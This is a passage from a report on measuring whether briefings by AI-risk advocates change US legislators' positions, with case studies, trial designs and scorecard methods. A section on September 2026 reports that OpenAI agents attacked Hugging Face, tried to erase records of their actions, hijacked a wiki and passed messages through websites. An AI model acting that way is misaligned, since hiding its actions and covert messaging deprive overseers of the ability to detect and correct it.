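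In the most prominent race, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost his primary, which may have frightened other legislators even though his side had more AI money. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future concentrated on primaries partly because it thought it could shape candidates' approach to AI policy in them.

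Both accounts describe what the group intended, and neither measures what legislators said. If the threat worked, its main effect would be to keep legislators from speaking about AI risk. A researcher could look for this effect by comparing how often members mentioned AI risk before and after the network's launch in August 2025, separately for members with and without a serious primary challenger. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

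The threat may be weaker after November. The two networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept (summarised in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Bores now calls an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But he is not a neutral source, and Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

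### Ted Lieu, 2023 to 2026

Lieu's own words suggest a smaller change than the apparent one, in which advocates won his support, lost it and won it back. In January 2023, he wrote in *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* that he was alarmed by AI "left unchecked and unregulated". His examples were a self-driving car that caused a crash, biased facial recognition and extremism on social media, and he didn't mention frontier models. He wanted a commission to plan a federal AI agency because he thought Congress would not approve one immediately.

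In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which proposes no law. In August he told a local audience that the most extreme kind of AI was "AI that can destroy the world" and linked it to the military's automated weapons, according to the Beverly Hills Courier (2023).

Lieu, then co-chair of the House task force on AI, told a reporter in 2024 that perhaps people should be scared of frontier models, but said that before he could legislate, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". The reporter presented this as a retreat from Lieu's alarm the year before. IBM, Meta and their allies were lobbying against strict rules at the time.

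By June 2025 Lieu was asking for a select committee on AI. Lieu (2025) explained that the task force had not discussed general-purpose AI agents because they "weren't really a thing yet". In November 2025 he called it "insane" not to regulate AI and again warned of AI that can destroy the world, according to his office's *REP LIEU TEDX TALK* (2025). Even so, the bill he introduced with Obernolte in April 2026 avoided testing requirements. "It is not designed to be controversial," he said in CNBC's *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). Three months later he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

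Lieu's awareness of the danger barely changed (he used the same phrase for it in 2023 and 2025), but the policy he was ready to put into a bill changed much more. A campaign that had counted his May 2023 signature as support for regulating frontier models would have had to record the loss of that support within about a year, even though signing never committed him to such regulation.

In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Ted Lieu's office presented his bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, on 21 July. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, so the disclosure can't have prompted the bill, though it may have affected the timing of the announcement.

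In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) gives two other reasons for his position that could have come first. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used an export order to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, which Lieu considered a blunt tool for an emergency. A year earlier, he had experimented with an AI agent but refused to give it access to his real email account because he couldn't predict what it would do.

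### Jay Obernolte, 2024 to 2026

Obernolte, who then chaired the task force, had been in talks with IBM and its allies for months when he called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" in an April 2024 interview. He said his colleagues had become more realistic, and that the dangers did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". IBM and OpenAI praised the task force's final report, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

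On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the 269-page draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes requirements that increase with the size of the developer. Judging by the quotations alone, Obernolte had gone from being a sceptic to writing binding rules.

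Yet he may never have changed his mind about licences. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the bill licenses the organisations that assess AI companies, and mentions no licence for developers. The power to suspend a model is harder to reconcile with his earlier tone, although he could support it because he worries about cyberattacks, without believing that machines will rebel.

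The June draft of the bill also offered the industry a valuable three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI notes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on. He may therefore have accepted audits partly to win Trahan's support. Leading the Future backed him in his primary that same week. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes the group's praise for "proven legislative champions".

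Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues. If he drops out over this, it will suggest that overriding state laws mattered more to him than the audits did.

| Change | Possible cause | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu's caution in 2024 | Industry lobbying | The timing fits, but no public list shows who met him |
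| | Leading a task force that needed both parties | Equally possible, and it overlapped with the lobbying |
| | No specific harm to legislate against | This is the reason he gave then, and his 2025 article is consistent with it |
| Lieu's bill in 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | It came after the draft |
| | The June export order | Possible: it came before the draft, and he cites it |
| | Briefings by advocates | Possible: several groups endorsed the bill, but none has published meeting dates |
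| Obernolte's scepticism in 2024 | Talks with IBM and its allies | The timing fits, but his statements from before the talks would be needed to show a change |
| | Views he already held | Equally possible, for the same reason |
| Obernolte's bill in 2026 | The July disclosure or the June export order | Both came after the 4 June draft |
| | A bargain over state laws | Best supported, by the draft's terms and the later dispute |
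| | Company briefings on cyber risks | Possible: Garbarino had discussed his roundtables with him |

### Preparing an office for the other side

Lieu's question from 2024 is a good test of the material a briefer leaves behind. An aide should have a one-page summary of the harm, the clause in the bill that addresses it, and the best objections with answers. The aide will need it when a lobbyist calls after the briefer has left.

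The Kill Switch Act might not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, the incident its sponsors cite, and opponents can use this obvious weakness. The bill covers incidents only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in an internal test, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Zelizer's experiment suggests that mentioning a flaw can reduce support, but an aide who learns of it from an opponent may also stop trusting the briefer. A better option in December 2026 is to ask the sponsors to fix the text before they reintroduce it.

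The second objection comes from other governments, which worry that Washington could cut off AI systems they depend on. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to a Reuters report cited by Politico. An aide to a member who cares about exports will probably hear this objection, so a briefer should have an answer ready.

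A campaign also has to decide how many of its visits should go to legislators who already support it. In the earlier example, 40 meetings with friendly members produced six new signatures, or three for every 20 meetings. Suppose 30 per cent of existing supporters would drop away without another visit, and a visit halves that share. Twenty visits would then keep three supporters, as many as 20 first meetings with friendly members would add. Nobody has measured the drop-off rate or the effect of a visit on it for AI, but a campaign that counts only new names will see no value in such counteractive lobbying.

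### Staff changes, lost seats and the party line

A legislator's position can lapse even if nobody lobbies against it. Often only one aide in an office understands the issue, and aides change jobs. If, for illustration, 30 per cent of a campaign's contacts left each year, about half would be gone after two years. A campaign should therefore have a second contact in each office and stay in touch with aides who leave, since many of them may go on to advise another member.

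Members also leave, and turnover will be large in January. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, and all existing cosponsorships lapse on 3 January. Lieu wants his bill passed before then, but in late November it was still in committee. If it doesn't pass, he and Nathaniel Moran will have to reintroduce it and every supporter will have to sign again, which will give campaigns an easy way to see which gains have lasted.

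Party leaders can also make a position politically harder or easier to hold. In mid-September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Republicans who had earlier called for guardrails are therefore the most interesting members to follow. Moran is an encouraging case. He co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act in July and, in November, after the president's remark, became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

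Democrats now face the opposite pressure, because their voters and several of their leaders want action on AI. Lieu joins the leadership in January as caucus chair. A Democrat who signs again may be following the party, so a campaign should compare briefed legislators with others in the same party.

### What the experiments say about repeated contact

The field experiments described earlier provide almost no evidence on how often to return to the same office, because none of them randomly varied the number of visits. Zelizer's briefings consisted of one conversation per bill. The effect of his criticism of the badly drafted bill is weak evidence that a message can last, since it comes from one bill in one session.

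The Pennsylvania State University trial combined continuing contact with other help, so nobody can tell how much the repeated contact contributed. Follow-up messages could also be one reason ControlAI's support rate in Britain rose.

A campaign could test whether a second visit helps keep supporters by randomly choosing which of them to visit again. Suppose it has 60 supporters among the offices it has already briefed and revisits 30 of them after three months. If 12 of the 30 supporters who weren't revisited later withdraw their support, compared with 6 of the 30 who were, the second visit looks worthwhile. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so several campaigns would need to pool their results before relying on the finding.

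### A follow-up schedule

The campaign should decide what counts as a lapse in a member's position before the first meeting, for the same reason it should choose its outcome in advance. Silence should not count, because most members say nothing about most subjects for months at a time.

| When | What to record | What would count as a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invitation | Everything the member said or signed on AI in the past year, and who handles AI in the office | Nothing yet |
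| Within a week of the meeting | Who attended, the exact request and the answer | Nothing yet, since a promise is not a public position |
| 30 days | Any public action, and which opponents have visited | The member withdraws a cosponsorship or speaks against the policy |
| Six months | New statements, questions and signatures, and whether the aide is still there | The same, or a new aide says that the member no longer supports the policy |
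| 60 days after a bill's reintroduction | Whether the member has signed again, and how the text has changed | The member refuses, or ignores two requests, when the text is substantially the same |
| One and two years | Votes, amendments and bills | The member votes against the policy or sponsors a measure to weaken it |

An extra check is worth making within two weeks of an aide's departure, an attack advertisement or a statement by a party leader. The reason for a lapse should go in a separate column. If Obernolte refuses to sign Trahan's new version of the bill, for example, the reason may be the changes to the bill rather than a change in the position he held in July.

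The campaign has to follow the offices it didn't invite just as closely, preferably with a coder who doesn't know which offices were invited. In the earlier hypothetical lottery, 18 of 100 invited offices cosponsored, compared with 10 of 100 uninvited ones. Suppose that after reintroduction 12 of the 18 and eight of the 10 sign again, and nobody new joins. The campaign could truthfully announce that two-thirds of the cosponsors it had invited stayed, but the effect of its invitations would have fallen by half, from eight percentage points to four.

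## Telling the effect of briefings from the effect of events

In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI within a few days of one another. Several alarming events happened in the same weeks, and Senator Bernie Sanders held a well-publicised closed briefing in the middle of them. Advocates had also been briefing congressional offices for more than three years, so a campaign could easily credit its own work for the change.

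### What happened, and in what order

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, gives the dates of the public warning by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, and of the calls for action that followed. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, gives the date and time of Sanders's briefing.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What members of Congress did |
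|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI discloses it on 21 July | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announce the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July |
| Late August and early September | Outside investigators report on the attack | Lieu and Bill Foster discuss an AI select committee with the House Democratic leader; Sanders and Greg Casar announce a plan to ban superintelligence |
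| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | Dozens call for action by 11 September |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes an essay in favour of slowing AI development | Sanders replies that slowing down is not enough |
| 15 September | The Future of Life Institute holds its public assembly in Washington | House Democrats meet privately to discuss AI |
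| 16 September, 4 to 5 p.m. | Sanders's closed briefing | |
| 23 and 24 September | | Sanders and Casar introduce their bills |
| November | Democrats win both chambers | House members launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus |

Hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, took part in the attack. They then tried to erase the records of their actions, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). More incidents came to light afterwards. Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months. In the week of Coxon's resignation, six research groups said that the agents had passed messages through at least ten more websites.

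Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, left after four months, gave up his shares and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. The next day, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new regulatory agency, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted urgent talks with China, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

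The Sanders briefing cannot have caused any of these responses, because it was still a week away. The briefing was partly a response to Coxon. In his letter of invitation on 9 September, Sanders cited Coxon's post and said he wanted to discuss "this recent incident". A briefing arranged because of an event will tend to coincide with changes in members' positions even if nobody learns anything from it.

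Coxon may also be getting credit for work that was already under way. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) says sources told Semafor that his resignation was the main motive for a safety bill that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Senators from two parties are unlikely to have got that far in two days, so he probably made an existing negotiation more urgent. Lieu and Foster had also gone to their party leader about a select committee the week before he resigned.

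Amodei's essay is harder to connect to anything members did. Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea of slowing down, and that Sanders responded to all three by demanding a pause and a ban. He had held that position since at least 3 September. Two days after the essay, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that Congress had no consensus to match the executives' apparent agreement. OpenAI supported the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself.

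### Who was in the room on 16 September

The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. No AI company was due to speak. Senators and House members attended, but the session has no official record, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), a Greek article based on NBC's reporting. The article identifies John Kennedy of Louisiana as the only Republican senator there.

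Kennedy had decided to offer his own "kill switch" measure before Hinton spoke to him, so the briefing does not explain that position. The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported on 15 September that he planned to offer it the next day. His interest in the subject may be why he accepted an invitation from a left-wing senator.

If Kennedy was the only Republican senator present, then Cruz, Thune and Josh Hawley were absent, though all three were already active on AI. Cruz had called the danger "scary stuff" on television, Thune was working on the bill with Klobuchar, and Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI and sent the company 16 questions. Rand Paul, who objected to shutdown rules, was also absent. With only one attendee, the result depends on which absentee is chosen, since comparing Kennedy with Paul would suggest that attendees and absentees differ greatly,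 while comparing him with Hawley would suggest almost no difference.

Among Democrats there is even less to compare, because nobody has published a full list of who came. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish report that also draws on NBC, quotes Lieu's view that people must control AI and never the reverse. Lieu had been saying similar things for three years. In the same report, Sanders said he thought members felt a growing urgency. In *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026), Tegmark said concern was finally breaking through in Washington. Both men may have been right about the mood, but Sanders was the host and Tegmark a speaker, and neither had a way to separate his own effect from Coxon's.

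The calendar made any later effect difficult to see. The House had only four days in session that week before a six-week recess, so its members had little chance to question witnesses or cosponsor anything until after the election. Sanders and Casar introduced the bills they had promised before the briefing. In early October, Democrats were still pressing the White House to release its secret framework for voluntary AI safety checks (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), but advocacy groups had already been demanding the framework before 16 September.

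*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. A member who took up AI in November may have been responding to those voters rather than to a briefing. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee late that month, so we cannot compare how attendees and absentees voted on it.

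The Senate had tried closed sessions on a larger scale in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine private forums on AI. Raw Story reported that more than 60 senators attended the first, and quoted Elizabeth Warren's complaint that they were not allowed to ask questions. Bills on deceptive election material and high-risk AI systems later failed. Hickok and Rotenberg blame this partly on the secrecy, because the public never heard the case for acting, while Schumer blamed Republicans. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, offered a simpler explanation in AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The forums could have changed several senators' positions without producing a law, but they show that famous speakers and high attendance are not enough to produce one.

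### Whether earlier briefings prepared members

An advocate could accept all of this and still claim credit for how members responded in September. On this view, the events prompted the response, but it took the form it did because someone had already explained the risk to members. An office that had heard of loss of control would recognise the Hugging Face attack as an example of it, and an office that already had a draft bill could announce it within days.

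Sanders fits this account well. In April 2026 he hosted a 75-minute panel at the Capitol, with Tegmark among the speakers, and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026). When Coxon resigned, Sanders already had a policy and knew whom to invite, and Lieu had a bill in committee. But both were committed before September, so their cases are weak evidence about the dozens of members who had said less.

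One counterexample is the most senior Democrat on a House committee, who told Axios anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who had come with extreme predictions like his had usually undermined their own credibility. The member had evidently met people with such warnings, and those meetings seem to have made the member less inclined to believe Coxon. The adviser Sam Silverman gave another reason for doubt in the Wall Street Journal article. He called the resignation a wake-up call and said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That may be exaggerated, but by its own totals ControlAI appears to have reached no more than a fifth of Congress.

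If the preparation theory is right, offices that had already been briefed should respond to the same event sooner than others, and with more specific statements. A call to "do something about AI" on 9 September would be weaker evidence for the theory than a proposal to limit AI systems that improve themselves. Someone could check the prediction by comparing the meeting dates held by ControlAI and similar groups with the times of members' posts, which are recorded to the minute.

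If briefed offices did respond sooner, the reason could still be their aides' existing interest in the issue rather than the briefings. That explanation would be ruled out if something other than the aides' interest had determined which offices got the early meetings.

### Random order of invitations

The strongest design a campaign can realistically use is to invite offices in random order. The campaign lists every office it wants to brief, shuffles the list with a random number generator, gives a copy to an outsider and works down from the top. On a date fixed in advance, it compares the public positions of the offices it has invited with those of the offices still waiting. The campaign eventually invites every office, so it gives up only its choice of whom to see first.

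Events do not bias this comparison. Suppose a group had drawn up such a list in June 2026 and invited the top half by the end of August. Both halves would have learned of Coxon's resignation on the same day, and their prior interest in AI would have differed only by chance. Any difference in what they did that week, beyond what chance would produce, would be the effect of the earlier invitation, which is the effect the preparation theory concerns.

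An event can still make the effect harder to detect. If it raises the share of uninvited offices that speak out from 10 to 50 per cent, their behaviour becomes much less predictable, and a test needs more than twice as many offices to find the same five-point effect. The result would also come from briefings held during a crisis, and briefings might work differently in a quiet year.

The design assumes that an invitation affects only the office that receives it. The measured effect will be too small if offices still waiting for an invitation take cues from invited ones, or if an aide forwards the briefer's memo to a friend in a waiting office.

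A campaign can reduce this spillover by randomly assigning whole state delegations, so that colleagues who talk a lot are in the same group. But members from one state also tend to act alike, so each additional member from a state provides less new information. The usual correction divides the number of offices by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a delegation and ρ measures how similar its members are, from 0 to 1. With about 10.7 members of Congress per state and a ρ of only 0.05, the divisor is 1.49, so the 535 offices provide as much information as about 360 independent ones. Assigning by state also doesn't prevent spillover between friends from different states, such as members of the same committee.

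When a lottery sets the order of briefings, an office far down the list may ask for an earlier meeting. The campaign will want to say yes, and it can, provided it still counts that office in the group the lottery assigned it to. Moving the office to another group would ruin the lottery.

### How many offices a test needs

Congress is small, and this limits even a perfect lottery. Researchers usually plan a trial with 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. If the briefings do nothing, the test will wrongly report an effect 5 per cent of the time. If they have the effect that the researchers planned for, it will find one 80 per cent of the time. The number of offices needed in each group, or arm, is then roughly:

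*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of uninvited offices that take the position and *p*₂ is the share of invited ones, while 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. Suppose invitations raise cosponsorship from 10 to 15 per cent, about the same gain in percentage points as in Zelizer's first trial in a state legislature. The formula then gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 offices per arm. A campaign would need about 1,360 offices in total, more than twice the 535 in Congress.

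With all 535 offices split into two equal groups, the smallest rise the test could reliably detect would be from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. For a House bill, which only the 435 House members can cosponsor, the rate would have to reach about 19 per cent.

If a campaign ran the test anyway and the true effect were five points, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of a significant result. With groups of this size, only a gap of about 5.6 points or more would count as significant, so every significant result would overstate the true effect. If several campaigns ran such trials and published only the significant results, funders would come to believe that briefings work better than they do.

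Refused meetings make an effect harder to detect. Suppose 60 per cent of invited offices accept, the invitation alone has no effect, and the baseline rate is 10 per cent both among offices that accept and among those that refuse. The smallest rise the test can detect across the whole invited group is about 8 points. To produce it, the rate among offices that took the meeting would have to rise by about 14 points, to 24 per cent. If a meeting adds only five points, the rate for the whole group rises by three, and the campaign would need about 1,770 offices per arm to detect that.

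The campaign would do better to hold the lottery after offices have accepted. In the same example, it first asks all 535 offices whether they would take a meeting that year, and 321 say yes. It then randomly picks half of those to brief in the spring and leaves the rest until the autumn. The groups are smaller, but nearly every office in the spring group gets a briefing, so the test can detect a smaller rise among willing offices, to about 21 per cent instead of 24. However, the result covers only offices willing to meet, and some of them may dislike having to wait six months.

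Recording several outcomes for each office also helps. For example, a campaign might track cosponsorships, signed letters, hearing questions and public statements. If a briefing raises each from 10 to 15 per cent, averaging the four cancels some of the noise and multiplies the required sample by [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] ÷ *k*, where *k* is the number of outcomes and *r* is how strongly they move together. With an *r* of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.475, so the campaign needs about 320 offices per arm instead of 680. That total of 640 still exceeds the 535 offices in Congress, but a trial using all 535 could detect a rise from 10 per cent to between 15 and 16 per cent.

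Averaging the four outcomes gains nothing if they all measure the same thing, as when an office announces its cosponsorship in a post and a press release. Including an outcome that a briefing cannot change, such as hearing questions from members whose committees never discuss AI, pulls the average effect toward zero. The campaign also has to choose the four outcomes before it starts.

Zelizer's method, which randomly selects the bills each office hears about, provides more statistical power. If four bills are introduced in both chambers and each office is briefed on two of them, 535 offices provide 1,070 briefed office-bill pairs and 1,070 unbriefed ones, before any refusals. In theory, that is enough to detect a five-point effect.

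### Staggered rollout

Many campaigns will not accept a lottery but have so few briefers that they still reach offices in waves, perhaps one state at a time or starting with one committee. A researcher can then compare each wave, in the months after its briefings, with the offices still waiting. If a campaign does let a lottery assign offices to waves, this design has all the strengths of random order and gives several comparisons instead of one.

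Without a lottery, the design assumes that when an office is briefed is unrelated to how its position would have changed without a briefing. That is rarely true for campaigns on AI risk. ControlAI, for example, began in Britain with parliamentarians it knew to be interested in AI. A wave like that would also have been the first to respond to the events of September, and the researcher would mistakenly attribute that response to the briefings.

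The problem is worst when the event itself changes the order in which offices are briefed. After 8 September, offices that had ignored earlier invitations may well have started asking for meetings. They would have been briefed and changed position in the same week, both because of Coxon. The campaign can guard against this by writing down its calendar in advance and analysing offices by their planned briefing dates.

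When briefings happen in waves, a study should compare each new wave only with offices that nobody has yet briefed. Suppose the March briefings are still adding two cosponsors a month in June. If the researcher uses the offices briefed in March as the comparison for the June wave, those gains will look like the normal trend, and the study will underestimate the effect of the June briefings.

Waves of briefings must be far enough apart for members to act between them. Two waves in the autumn of 2026 would both have fallen mostly within the recess. The new Congress in January 2027 is a better opportunity because cosponsor lists start empty and a campaign could fix the order of its waves before any member signs on.

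### Before and after, with similar offices

A campaign that has finished its meetings can still look for unbriefed offices that resemble the briefed ones in party, committee, district and past statements on AI. It can then compare how much the two groups' public positions changed. The groups can start from different positions, but the comparison assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the briefings.

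Events as large as those of September make that assumption much harder to defend. Suppose 10 per cent of briefed offices mentioned catastrophic AI risk in the first half of 2026 and 40 per cent in the second, while the share among similar unbriefed offices rose from 5 to 25 per cent. The briefed offices gained 30 points and the others 20, so the briefings appear to have added 10 points.

But the rate quadrupled in the briefed offices and rose fivefold in the unbriefed ones. If events multiply whatever concern an office already has, the briefings appear to have had a negative effect. The figures do not show whether events multiply concern or add to it, though a campaign will naturally prefer the additive assumption, which credits the briefings with 10 points.

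An earlier event offers a partial check. Suppose a group briefed its offices in August, after OpenAI's disclosure in July. A researcher could see whether those offices had already reacted more strongly than their matches in July. If they had, their stronger reaction in September probably reflects how such offices usually react, not the briefings. If the two sets of offices had reacted equally in July and only the briefed ones reacted more strongly in September, the evidence that the briefings had an effect would be much stronger, though the two events were different and offices can change over a summer.

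Spillover affects this design too, probably more than it affects a lottery. The best matches for a briefed office are often its closest allies, which are also the offices most likely to have heard about the briefing from it. Choosing more distant matches reduces the spillover but makes the offices less alike.

### Process tracing

When the question concerns one legislator, a comparison group cannot answer it. Researchers can instead use process tracing, in which they list the possible causes of a decision, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it. This is the weakest of these designs for estimating how well briefings work in general, because it covers one case at a time and depends on the researcher's judgement of how strong each piece of evidence is. But it can settle a single claim. For example, the Sanders briefing did not cause Kennedy's announcement, because the announcement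 came first.

Most evidence only makes it more or less likely that a briefing changed a legislator's position. Suppose a senator attends a closed briefing and two weeks later cosponsors a bill to pause AI development. Before looking at the details, a researcher estimates a 20 per cent chance that the briefing was decisive, meaning that the senator would not have cosponsored the bill without it. The researcher then finds a distinctive phrase from the briefing in the senator's speech. The researcher thinks there was a 30 per cent chance of this if the briefing was decisive and a 6 per cent chance if it was not, so the phrase is five times as likely in the first case. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

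Odds of 20 to 80 are 0.25. Multiplying them by five gives 1.25, so the clue raises the chance that the briefing was decisive from 20 per cent to 1.25 ÷ 2.25, or about 56 per cent. Someone who started at 10 per cent would end at about 36, and someone who started at 40 would end at about 77, so people who disagreed about the campaign before will probably still disagree.

The factor of five is the easiest number to get wrong. Hinton called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl", and said of the time left to act, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." Both phrases are distinctive enough to trace, but he spoke to reporters straight after the briefing and news reports carried both, so a senator who did not attend could have picked them up. If that raises the chance of a senator using such a phrase when the briefing was not decisive from 6 per cent to 20, the phrase is only one and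 a half times as likely when the briefing was decisive, and the probability that the briefing was decisive drops from 56 per cent to 27.

A senator who had already decided to sign a letter may still borrow a phrase from a briefing, so the phrase is evidence of where the wording came from but says very little about why the senator signed. Better evidence would be a staff memo from before the briefing that advised against signing and a later one that cited the briefing and advised signing. Offices rarely release such memos, but a friendly aide might describe them. If the same aide wrote the second memo and the senator's speech, the memo and the borrowed phrase are not independent evidence.

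If the phrase never appears, the briefing is slightly less likely to have convinced the senator. On the same illustrative figures, the chance falls only from 20 per cent to about 16, because even a senator whom the briefing had convinced would usually use different words.

A campaign can make its message easier to trace with almost no extra effort. It could write two accurate descriptions of the same risk, keep both out of its public material, and randomly assign which offices receive each one. If an uninvited office later uses one of the descriptions, the campaign will know that its message has spread and from which group of offices, and can correct for spillover it would otherwise have missed. The method stops working once either description appears in public, such as in a newspaper article by the campaign's staff.

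## How advocacy organisations and their funders judge the work

Few advocacy groups run randomised trials. Some score each legislator's public actions, some interview people who follow politics professionally, and some write a reasoned account of how they contributed to a result. Charities and foundations developed these methods for causes such as foreign aid and preschool. An AI-risk campaign can use them too, but they will have the same faults.

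### Champion scorecards

CARE, an international aid charity, has taken more than 100 members of Congress abroad to see aid projects. To find out whether the travellers then did more for foreign aid, it developed a champion scorecard with the Aspen Institute, a Washington policy institute. CARE's *Advocacy Scorecards* (2021) sets out the method, which would work in much the same way for AI:

1. Choose the legislators, few enough for the staff to follow closely.
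2. List the actions that would show support, from asking for information, through speaking in public, to drafting a bill.
3. Give each action a score from 1 to 5, with the highest scores for actions closest to a change in policy.
4. Search news reports, hearing transcripts and the charity's own notes for these actions, both before the trip and after it.
5. Multiply each action's score by the number of times the legislator took it, and add up the results for each period.

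The scorecard produces a graph of the legislator's activity over time. *Champions and "Champion-ness"*, by Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro of the Aspen Institute, calls this a "reasonably objective" way to measure what people do. The weights are less objective, and the CARE manager in charge of the scorecard told Aylward, in *Week 45*, that the scoring was subjective but "a place to start".

The most common fault of scorecards is that they overrate members who talk a lot. Suppose an AI campaign gives 2 points for a post about loss of control and 5 for cosponsoring a bill. A member who posts ten times scores 20, four times as many points as one who cosponsors the bill without posting. Aspen and CARE encountered this problem when they adapted the scorecard for officials in the executive branch. In CARE's *Evaluating Advocacy for Policy Implementation* (2017), one State Department official scored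 344 points, 244 of them for raising awareness. An official at the government's aid agency scored less, but almost entirely for carrying out the policy, which the evaluators considered more significant. They suspected that speeches dominated the scores partly because speeches are easy to find. A campaign can avoid the problem by not adding points from different categories together.

CARE's list of actions a legislator might take includes meeting the charity and asking it for information. If an AI campaign copied that list, every briefing would raise the legislator's score, even if nobody in the office had listened.

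A scorecard also has no comparison group. CARE's guide warns that nobody can prove why an official voted a certain way unless the official tells them. Yet it presents the scores of Lynn Woolsey, a former congresswoman who went to Tanzania with the charity, and concludes that "clearly our advocacy work paid off!" But a member who agrees to fly to Tanzania is probably already becoming more interested in aid. The earlier 2017 report on officials found that the scorecard helped CARE follow progress but gave few insights into the charity's own contribution.

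Sharing a score with a legislator's office can affect the next score. Aylward describes a congresswoman who was very active after her trip and then lost momentum. CARE showed the graph of her activity to her chief of staff, and she later cosponsored a relevant bill. This was good advocacy, but her next score partly reflected that conversation. A campaign that shares scores in this way should log the conversation as another contact.

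To help judge whether advocacy had influenced officials, Aspen and CARE also compared officials' statements with 33 points that CARE had been making about child marriage. In about 65 per cent of the longer statements, officials mentioned the subject only briefly. Few other groups were making the same points, so officials' repetition of them was some evidence that they had heard CARE and its allies. The evaluators expected the method to work badly on issues where many groups were active, and AI risk had become such an issue by late 2026. The method might still suit a campaign making an unusual point, such as one about how a particular bill defines superintelligence.

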